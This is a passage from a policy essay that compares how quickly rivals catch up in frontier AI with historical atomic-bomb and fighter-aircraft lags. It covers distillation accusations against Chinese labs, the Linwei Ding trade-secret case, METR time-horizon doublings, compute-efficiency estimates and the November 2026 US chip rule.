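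By July, Anthropic had also accused Alibaba and Z.ai of distillation, according to Fortune (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI then issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement". At the end of September, OpenAI accused Moonshot, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

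The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 more than six months after R1. GPT-5 therefore cannot have helped with the original R1, the model that showed how quickly a rival could match o1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

The agencies also allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had made generally available only five weeks before Kimi K3 came out. If the allegation is true, distillation can carry behaviour from one product to another in about a month, but data that arrived so late probably affected only the final stages of training. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that when American officials first made claims about the model in July, researchers pointed to a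 lack of evidence, and some to the model's own technical innovations.

The Chinese government rejected the advisory the day after its release. The foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry also called the claims groundless, but said distillation was common practice, including among American companies, and accused the United States of a double standard. In July, Beijing had itself accused American companies of training their models on Chinese examples, according to AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

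The accusations against the Chinese companies come from competitors and a rival government, and no court has tested them. Large-scale distillation quite likely happened, because Anthropic's account is specific and the method is cheap. How much it helped the companies is much less certain.

### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented theft of AI secrets involved data-centre technology. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, uploaded more than 2,000 confidential pages to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. Meanwhile, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and started another,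 telling investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning.

Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August for lack of evidence but upheld the trade secret convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

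On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The United States then imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing against his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

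The court found that Ding stole trade secrets but did not find that he stole them for China. Prosecutors did not have to prove that the files helped anyone catch up. A company with the plans for a Google chip would still need a factory able to make it, much as Soviet engineers with plans for a bomb still needed plutonium.

### Two incidents in October 2026

On 9 October 2026 police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). A hidden microphone would mostly pick up plans and general ideas, and any technical details people mentioned.

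The other case was an intrusion from outside. Researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk and breaking the rules for reporting security flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

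An intruder who reached the weights could copy a finished model as fast as the network allowed. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that stealing GPT-4's weights without the training recipe would not help China much, but that stealing weights would matter far more once models could do AI research.

### How this differs from atomic espionage

Fuchs and Hall spied mainly out of political conviction, whereas Ding was trying to build a company. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* predicts that money will matter more in AI because private companies do most of the work, and it suggests nationalism and a belief in open-source software as other possible motives. A British court sentenced Fuchs to 14 years, while Ding received less than one, though he was convicted of commercial theft, not of helping a foreign state.

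The Manhattan Project vetted its staff, however imperfectly, while Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that AI companies did almost no background checks. But background checks would not catch many of the people who spread AI techniques, because they move openly from one company to another. A Los Alamos physicist could not resign and take a better-paid job at Kurchatov's laboratory. The nearest equivalent was the group of British scientists who went home after the war and helped build their own country's bomb. Even spies who escaped to the Soviet Union were of limited use there because their hosts did not fully trust them. Someone hired openly by a competitor is unlikely to face that distrust.

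The bomb project also had no customers, whereas an AI company earns money by letting people use its model, and a competitor could use any of the model's answers as training data. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate that companies have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to use.

### How much each route contributes

Estimates of how much each route helps rivals catch up are rough and conflicting. The three US agencies consider distillation central to Chinese development, while Lambert does not think it is crucial. Epoch AI's view falls between them. It doubts that companies with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power can compete by out-inventing them, because the leaders also have talented researchers and can run more experiments. Copying published or leaked ideas helps, but the leaders copy too. Distillation favours the follower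 more clearly, and Epoch tentatively guesses that it lets a company get close to the frontier with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less.

There is little evidence for that guess. Olmo 3, for example, outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only one part of its training. Epoch AI also looked for indirect evidence, reasoning that companies that learn from the leaders should need fewer experiments, so final training runs should take up a larger share of their research computing. This was true of MiniMax but not of Z.ai, and with data from only three companies, Epoch called the result inconclusive.

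None of these estimates is in months. As with the Soviet bomb, nobody knows when a company such as Moonshot would have reached the same level without help. It could instead have paid human experts to write solutions, or generated data with an open-weight model. If a rival can learn the same trick from a paper or from a recruit, the leader gains nothing unless it blocks both routes, which might gain it months. The current American crackdown on distillation does not provide a clear test, because the United States is tightening chip controls at the same time and either policy could be the cause if Chinese models fall further behind.

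## Why AI lags run to months and weapons lags ran to years

Rivals have read published science, bought products and stolen documents in weapons and in AI alike. Yet the Soviet Union needed four years to match the first atomic bomb, China put a stealth fighter into service 12 years after the F-22, and AI developers usually match a leading model in less than a year. Seven features of the technologies could explain the difference:

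| | Atomic bomb | Stealth aircraft | Jet engines | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One round of building and testing | Months to years | Years | Hundreds of running hours, plus new parts | Hours or days for small trials, weeks or months for a full run |
| Form of the method | Drawings and workshop skill | Drawings, software and workshop skill | Drawings and workshop skill | Mostly code and written settings |
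| Can rivals buy the product? | No | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Published science | Basic nuclear physics | Radar theory | Broad principles | Many complete methods |
| Equipment | Plants built for the purpose | Specialised factories | Specialised factories | General-purpose AI chips |
| Effect of a small error | Often tolerable in a crude bomb | Can make the aircraft visible | Can destroy the engine | Usually a wrong answer |
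| Able rivals | Very few | Very few | Four other countries | At least nine companies |

### Experiments, code and small errors

AI developers learn from failures sooner than weapons designers do. A full training run takes weeks or months, but engineers first try their ideas on many small models at once and see results within hours or days. Nobody can shrink an atomic bomb in the same way, because a piece of plutonium too small to sustain a chain reaction does not explode. After its second failed test, in April 1953, the Livermore laboratory waited a year for its next one, which also went badly.

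Moonshot released four versions of its Kimi model between 27 January and 16 July 2026. They scored 148.2, 151.0, 150.5 and 157.3 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The third, a version for programming, was no better overall than the second, but a much stronger model followed five weeks later. Moonshot must already have been working on that model when it released the third. Another advantage of the field is that a developer with enough chips can start the next attempt before it has finished the last.

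A training method is also largely a computer program. A complete program contains every step the machine must carry out, including those its writers took for granted, whereas the circuit diagram for the TEA laser left out where to put the capacitor. Fighter aircraft contain millions of lines of code too, but a thief who copied an F-35's flight software would need an aircraft that responded to the controls in exactly the same way. Training code needs only a similar cluster of chips. Engineers still have to adapt it if the chips differ, and a rival that has only a published paper must first write the code.

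Small errors do much more harm in an aircraft than in an AI model. Gilli and Gilli wrote in The Diplomat that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. If that means one failure per thousand flights, a fleet of 100 aircraft each making 100 flights a year would have ten engine failures a year. In War on the Rocks, they gave 5.9 defects per thousand lines of code as an example of a fairly low error rate in software. At that rate, the F-35's 5.6 million lines would contain about 33,000 defects, any of which might matter in flight.

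Users of AI tolerate a much higher failure rate than an air force would accept in an engine, because a programmer can check a model's answer and ask again if it is wrong. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. A 50 percent success rate is a sensible standard for that purpose.

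This tolerance helps a follower sell an imperfect copy, but it does not make training easy. A wrong setting or an undetected hardware fault can waste weeks of computing on a large run.

### What rivals can read, buy and use

A competitor can buy access to a new AI model on the day of its release and ask both that model and its own the same questions. This shows the competitor almost at once how far behind it is, and it can train its own model on the new model's answers. China cannot compare its J-20 fighter with the American F-22 in this way, because it cannot arrange a mock battle between them.

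However, buying a product is not always enough to copy it, as China found with the engines in its Russian Su-35s. Engineers can measure a purchased engine, but they can't make new turbine blades from its performance data in the way that developers can train a competing model on another model's answers.

AI equipment is less specialised than weapons equipment. Hanford's reactors were good for making plutonium and little else. A cluster of AI chips can run a model for customers one week and train a new one the next, and a company that does not own enough chips can rent them. A rival with a cluster can therefore switch to a new technique without building a new plant, though chips can still be scarce.

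Weapons designers also had published science, so its availability explains less of the difference in lags than one might expect. The Soviet Union did not build a stealth aircraft from Ufimtsev's radar theory. AI publications cover more of the work needed to reproduce a result. DeepSeek's paper on R1 described a training procedure from start to finish, whereas an aircraft factory could not have learned from a radar paper how to fit panels accurately enough.

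Many people also have the practical skills that AI work uses. Dennis describes something similar among American physicists of the 1930s, when nearly every technically minded man had been a radio amateur. Building their own sets had taught them to solder, read circuit diagrams and work out why a valve had failed, skills the Manhattan Project relied on. Students today can learn to train small models with free software and a few rented chips, so companies in several countries can recruit people who already know the basics.

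### The number of able rivals

Within 12 months of GPT-5's release in August 2025, nine other developers had passed its score on the capabilities index, according to Epoch AI's best estimates. Five were American (Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Thinking Machines) and four were Chinese (Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek). Google took a little over three months, the fifth developer took eight months, and the last took almost 12.

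The short lags people usually quote in AI therefore depend partly on the large number of rivals. Some developer is usually already working on a similar idea or has a large training run ready to start, so it matters little if others are slow. In 1945 the Soviet Union was the only serious rival outside the wartime alliance of the United States, Britain and Canada. But the number of rivals explains only part of the difference, because even the slowest of the nine AI developers took only a quarter as long as the Soviet Union.

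### Finding out what to do, and doing it

A lag is the time a rival takes to find out what to do plus the time it then takes to do it. The seven features affect these two parts differently.

Almost all of the lag in public-key cryptography was the time other people took to find the idea. GCHQ had a practical method to itself for about four years, even though the method needed no plant or rare materials. Outsiders had no product to examine, and few of them were looking. OpenAI's o1-preview, by contrast, was a public product with several well-funded rivals, which released the first competing models within four months. The cases are half a century apart, so other things may have mattered too, but they suggest that a visible product and many able rivals do more to spread an idea than cheap experiments do.

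The idea behind jet engines has been public for decades, so nearly all of the lag in building them is the time it takes to do the work. The work probably also accounted for nearly all of the lag in the Soviet bomb project once it had the stolen design. In AI, the work takes less time because experiments are short, chips are general-purpose, errors are tolerable and the method is code.

### Skills that AI developers cannot write down

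Building a frontier model takes code, chips and data, but developers also rely on judgment about which research to pursue, which data to use and how to rescue a large training run that is going wrong. If these skills are as hard to pass on as a bomb designer's, AI leads should last longer than they do, or the leaders may have an advantage that the usual measurements miss.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote in 2016 that the "taste" academics talk about is real. When a student proposes a problem, an experienced supervisor judges its importance, difficulty and history in a split second, and the student often has to read the verdict from the supervisor's face. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, reported in 2020 that advanced doctoral students at Berkeley had much better taste than beginners, and that professors' taste was better still.

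Shah's observation suggests that taste takes years to develop. Taste would prolong a lead only if researchers at the leading AI company had better taste than those at the second-best, which the observation does not show.

Taste may also matter more for leading than for following. Michael Polanyi thought the greatness of a discovery depended on how much tacit knowledge it took to choose the problem. A follower can copy the leader's choice. Once OpenAI had released o1-preview, Alibaba and DeepSeek still needed the skill to make its approach work, but they did not need exceptional judgment to see that it was worth trying.

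Debugging and the choice of data are therefore more plausible obstacles for a follower. Some faults appear only when thousands of chips run together for weeks, so engineers cannot learn to deal with them on a small cluster. A competitor that followed DeepSeek's paper on R1 still had to choose its own training problems and decide how hard to make them. Neither skill is wholly tacit, since a company can record which faults occurred and which data helped. But a newcomer may not be able to work out from those records what to do with a new model.

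Evidence from 2026 suggests that this kind of judgment is still hard to automate. In one of METR's tests, AI models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at judging the quality of philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has made models much better at coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers, but it is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

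Anthropic's treatment of its own secrets suggests the opposite. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers." The company evidently thought that rivals could learn something valuable from a written report, without hiring anyone or watching the work. This is only modest evidence, since a company loses little by removing a passage that might turn out to be harmless.

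The past two years offer stronger evidence against tacit skill as a lasting barrier. Within a year, nine other developers had enough skill to train models that matched GPT-5's score.

### Whether hiring and AI tools move the skill

Hiring experienced people clearly shortens the lag. Former OpenAI staff founded Thinking Machines in February 2025, and 17 months later one of its models narrowly passed GPT-5's score. Livermore, which had few experienced designers, took 30 months to reach its first successful test. The comparison favors Thinking Machines, because GPT-5 was already 11 months old by then and Thinking Machines had help from a Chinese model's data.

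Hiring explains much less about China, whose companies must have developed most of the skill themselves. Dennis concluded something similar about the Soviet and British bombs, where tacit knowledge was "invented anew" more than it was passed on. A company that can run hundreds of small experiments will reinvent this kind of knowledge faster than a laboratory that tests a bomb once or twice a year.

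AI coding tools could also spread skill by letting companies buy it, as happened when manufacturers began selling machines that copied DNA. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company's systems could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up a system.

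More detailed figures followed in November. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs and, without human help, finished 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference, which means running a finished model. OpenAI's September claim about tasks lasting days concerned agents working under human direction, so the 46 percent figure need not contradict it.

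If these results carry over to other companies, agents will make some debugging skill easier to transfer before they do the same for research taste. A new developer could use an agent to watch a training run and catch common faults, which once required an engineer who had seen them before. The developer would still have to decide what to train and why.

The tools are also expensive. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, which would come to almost $6 million over 250 working days. A rich company can buy these tools as a substitute for experience, but a poorer one may find it cheaper to hire an experienced engineer.

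Such tools may even lengthen lags, because the leader has its own newest model before anyone else does. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. Suppose a leader that is four months ahead doubles its pace while its rival carries on as before. A year later, the rival will be at a level the leader reached eight months earlier, so the lag will have doubled. If the rival gets equally good tools soon afterwards, much of that effect will disappear.

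Coding tools therefore make execution easier to copy, but it is too early to say whether they help followers more than leaders.

### Lags in generations

Calendar time is a misleading way to compare AI, which changes every few months, with fighter aircraft, which change every few decades. A rival four months behind in AI may have missed much more than one ten years behind in fighters.

China's lag looks small when measured in aircraft generations. The F-22 and the J-20 are both fifth-generation fighters, which roughly means that they combine stealth with advanced sensors and software. The United States put only one newer stealth fighter, the F-35, into service between the F-22's debut and the J-20's, so China was chasing an aircraft that was still close to the frontier.

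AI developers chase models that are soon out of date. The following table takes five models that set a record on the capabilities index, using Epoch AI's data from September 2026, and counts how many newer records there had been by the time a Chinese model passed each one:

| Record-setting model | Released | First Chinese model to pass it | Lag | Newer records by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
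| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (Alibaba) | 7 months | 3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 9 months | 5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | 8 months | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max (Alibaba) | 6 months | 4 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 5 months | 3 |

Chinese developers matched old results in under a year, but by this count they were three to five releases behind the frontier each time.

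But a release is a poor unit, because some releases beat the previous record by very little. GPT-5 Pro scored only 0.3 points more than GPT-5, which is too small a gain to count as a new generation. Counting whole version numbers gives a very different result. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months later, so a four-month lag is about a seventh of the time between them. A company can change either count by renaming a product.

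Lags are easier to compare across fields when measured against the time it takes to develop a system. The American bomb project took three years and the Soviet Union tested its bomb four years after the Americans, so the lag was about 1.3 times as long as the original project. The F-22 took about 20 years to develop, so the J-20's 12-year lag was about 0.6 times as long. A company that already understands a new AI method might need three months to train a model with it, which would make a four-month lag about 1.3 times as long. The AI ratio should probably be lower, because the three months cover only training and not the earlier research. These ratios are crude, but they suggest that AI rivals are not unusually fast by the standards of their own field, where all development is quick.

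### Lags in doublings

METR's measurements make it possible to adjust more exactly for the pace of AI. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment and colleagues estimated in November 2026 that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a lag of L months is L ÷ 3.6 doublings, so the leader can handle tasks 2^(L ÷ 3.6) times as long as its rival can.

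At that rate, a four-month lag is 1.1 doublings, so the leader can handle tasks about 2.2 times as long. A seven-month lag is 1.9 doublings, or tasks almost four times as long. The best public models had reached a horizon of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. A rival four months behind would manage about 12.5 hours, and one seven months behind about seven. If horizons doubled only once a year, a leader four months ahead could handle tasks just 26 percent longer.

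The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes people, including tasks that no human tester had finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, which would put a four-month lag between 1.0 and 1.2 doublings. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a consistent error in the human times could more than double them or cut them by more than half. The figure of 27 hours is therefore rough, but such an error would affect the leader's and follower's horizons alike and leave the ratio between them much the same. The doubling time might still be biased if METR used stronger human testers for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not rule out.

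Doublings of the time horizon may not all represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models from their results on 228 tasks. Between about two minutes and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A rival one doubling behind in that range may have been almost as capable as the leader. The leading models are now well past it, so a similar lag probably matters more today.

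No comparable figure exists for fighters or bombs, so doublings can't be used to convert a four-month lag in AI into an equivalent lag in weapons. They do show that the leader gains a lot in those four months. Someone preparing for rivals to acquire a particular dangerous ability needs to know the lag in months, while someone comparing the strength of two developers needs to know how much more the leader can do.

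### The choice of cases

The weapons in this comparison are a biased sample of military technology, because historians and intelligence agencies paid most attention to the technologies that governments guarded most closely or that rivals had most trouble copying. A weapon that rivals copied within a few years leaves less to explain and isn't counted as a lasting lead.

Gilli and Gilli were arguing against scholars who assumed that a rising state could close the gap cheaply by using the leader's research. They needed an example of slow copying, and they used stealth fighters. Chinese missiles might have given a different impression. *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, published in 2014 by the USCC, a commission advising the US Congress, named missiles as one of the few areas where China's own applied research was good enough to build modern weapons. It also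 judged that manufacturing was no longer an obstacle. That was too optimistic about engines, as the explosion of a WS-15 on the test stand showed a year later, but China did have less trouble with some weapons than with others.

Close attention to a technology can lengthen a lag as well as make it well known. The United States and Britain tried to buy up the world's uranium because they were worried about the bomb, so the Soviet lag was partly a result of their efforts to prolong it. They would have done less to slow the spread of a less important technology.

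AI lags have their own selection problem, which makes them look shorter. The table of Chinese models includes only records that a Chinese model had passed. By mid-August 2026, no Chinese model had passed GPT-5.4 Pro, released more than five months earlier, or the two later record-holders, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5. Leaving out lags that are still running lowers the average. Benchmarks also tend to cover abilities that many companies are trying to improve, so a technique that only one company had thought of might go unmatched for years without anyone outside noticing.

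Choosing easier weapons cases would narrow the difference in lag between the two fields but probably not remove it. The Soviet Union had three complete B-29s and a direct order from Stalin, and still took almost two years to fly a copy. Epoch AI found that Chinese developers lagged behind American models by at most 14 months, in the case of GPT-4.

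## Scarce materials: uranium then, AI chips now

A government that cannot keep a technique secret can still try to deny rivals the materials they need to use it. In the 1940s General Groves tried to buy up the world's uranium. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Few places can make either advanced chips or fissile material, but developers can make do with fewer chips as techniques improve, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb can be reduced only so far.

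### How chips resemble fissile material

The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, including those Nvidia designs. It depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Chip factories are about as hard to hide as enrichment plants were. So are the largest data centres, because they use so much power. Unlike ideas, servers also have to be shipped, so customs officers can stop them.

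*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* observed that advanced AI, unlike the Manhattan Project, did not obviously need a huge industrial effort to purify rare materials. But it said that physical engineering might again separate the leading country from the rest if trade in chips became more restricted. That has largely happened. China now depends more on the chips it can make itself. Soviet prospectors found large uranium deposits within about a year of Hiroshima, but learning to make chips takes longer.

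### How chips differ

A bomb needs a minimum amount of material, the critical mass, because a chain reaction dies out in anything smaller. A country with half the plutonium it needs can't build a bomb. Better designs compress the material, which lowers the minimum but doesn't eliminate it.

A developer with half the chips it wants can still train a model by taking twice as long or accepting a weaker result. Better techniques also steadily reduce the number of chips it needs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. DeepSeek used about a fifth as many to train R1, which came out 22 months later and scored about 14 points higher on the capabilities index.

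Unlike a bomb-maker, who cannot rent plutonium, an AI developer can also rent chips in a data centre abroad and download the finished model. Renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips cost about $7 an hour in November 2026, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Chips also have many ordinary uses, so a government that restricts them hurts its own exporters and comes under pressure to make exceptions.

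Chips are easier to control than plutonium in one respect, because they go out of date within a few years, whereas almost all the plutonium made in 1949 would still be there today. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the growth in computing power per dollar at about 1.3 times a year. At that rate, the same money buys almost three times as much computing power after four years. A country that loses access to new chips therefore falls behind even if it keeps every chip it has, unless its own factories can supply them.

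### What a lead in techniques is worth in chips

Because better techniques save computing power, it is possible to work out how many extra chips a lead in techniques is worth. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimated how fast techniques improve. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on the number of operations in its training, F:

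C = k ln F + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra computing, and b is the quality of the techniques. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same recipe, and it averaged 0.168 over three generations of Llama models. Among the most capable models, b rose by an estimated 0.297 a year. The computing needed to reach a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

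At that rate, a rival whose techniques are L months behind the leader's would need 6^(L ÷ 12) times as much computing power to train an equally good model. That is about 1.8 times as much for a four-month lag and about 2.8 times as much for a seven-month lag.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The range that Ho and colleagues give runs from no improvement at all to fiftyfold a year, largely because one of the three Llama generations gave a much lower k than the others and they could not explain why. Other estimates are lower:

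| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source | Value of a 4-month lead | Value of a 7-month lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 3 times | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 1.4 times | 1.9 times |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 9 times | Ho and colleagues, models with the best techniques only | 2.1 times | 3.6 times |

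The calculation assumes that techniques improve steadily, although a discovery such as training models to reason can bring a large gain at once. It also assumes that a technique saves the same share of computing in small and large training runs.

A more serious problem is that the measured lags of four and seven months are lags in capability, so a rival may be behind because it has fewer chips. According to Ho and colleagues, the capability of the best models rises by about 0.55 units a year. A developer with the leader's techniques and a tenth of its computing power would be 0.39 units behind (0.168 × ln 10), or about eight months. Some Chinese companies have roughly that share of the leaders' computing power and have trailed by less than eight months. If the estimate is right, either their techniques are barely behind or distillation is making up the difference.

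The figures from Ho and colleagues imply that techniques account for a little over half of the yearly rise in capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives techniques a larger role, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the rise in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, was 5 × 10^26.

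Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computing behind Claude models had typically been too high. If those overestimates have grown over time, outsiders have credited chips with gains that came from techniques, and the yearly factor of six is too low. The pace may also have picked up since 2025. If techniques have improved twice as fast, in line with METR's estimate for Anthropic's models, the yearly factor would be 36 and a four-month lead would be equivalent to having 3.3 times the computing power.

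Even so, Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true because developers need chips for the experiments that produce new techniques as well as for the final training run.

### The American rule of November 2026

American policy on chips moved in both directions during 2026. In January the government loosened its rules on selling China chips such as Nvidia's H200, replacing a presumption that it would refuse licences with case-by-case review, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. In May the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, issued formal guidance reminding exporters that they needed a licence to supply advanced chips to China-based companies anywhere in the world (BIS, 2026).

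The question of renting chips remained. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and using GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, reports that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment.

A new rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to stop companies from getting round the restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies based in China, or to their foreign subsidiaries. Data centres that were already doing this have 90 days to get a licence.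 The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for American-based customers.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 rates about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 of them. Working at 40 percent of their top speed, 760 H200s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, but only about five months to perform 4.2 × 10^24, which is Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2 Thinking, released by Moonshot in November 2025.

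A fixed limit also gets weaker as techniques improve. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, those 760 chips could match the result of today's ten-year run in 21 months if they started a year from now, and in under four months if they started a year later. The leaders will have more capable models by then, but any danger from a model of today's ability will remain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that inspectors would have to monitor a growing amount of computing power, or a large amount from the start.

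Kaplan's figures made this worry more urgent. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) cited a proposal, Plan A, which held that developers could safely publish new techniques because inspectors would watch every cluster large enough to use them. If 10^26 operations are enough for a frontier model, many more clusters are large enough. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan had described most, but not all, of the year's Claude models, so the most powerful may have used more operations.

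So far there are only forecasts of the rule's effect on Chinese developers. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or longer if it loses all overseas computing. If each new model is four months behind the leader at release, the average lag is seven months with releases every six months and ten months with yearly releases. This assumes that each release would still come as close to the frontier, which would be harder with less computing power. But Moonshot may keep some access, because the rule allows smaller rentals and the government can grant licences.

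### Restricting chips and techniques together

The stolen plutonium design offered the Soviet Union a way around its shortage of good uranium ore, which shows why it can help to restrict both materials and knowledge. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that limits on information and on materials might reinforce each other in AI too, because a rival short of one can make up for it with the other.

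Suppose a leader has ten times as many chips as its rival and a seven-month lead in techniques, which multiplies its effective computing power by another 2.8. Its combined advantage is 28-fold. If the rival steals the techniques, the advantage falls to 10-fold. If the rival gets as many chips as the leader but not the techniques, it falls to 2.8-fold. On the estimates from Ho and colleagues, a 28-fold advantage is worth about twelve months of progress, a 10-fold advantage about eight, and a 2.8-fold advantage about four. Restricting both chips and techniques therefore delays the rival by the sum of the delays from restricting each alone.

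The combined delay could be longer than that, because many techniques improve efficiency more in larger training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10^25. A rival with few chips would gain less from stealing such a method, and might not discover it in small experiments.

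Rivals also need chips to find techniques of their own. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which the pace of discovery is proportional to research labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. By that formula, a company with the same research labour as the leader but a tenth of its computing power would discover techniques 35 percent as fast. The exponents are assumptions, but having less computing power does slow discovery, because researchers need it to test which of their ideas work.

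Z.ai seems to be short of both. It planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 and missed the date. One source told The Business Times that this was partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, and that the new limits on computing could delay the model until 2027.

### Does shortage make rivals more efficient?

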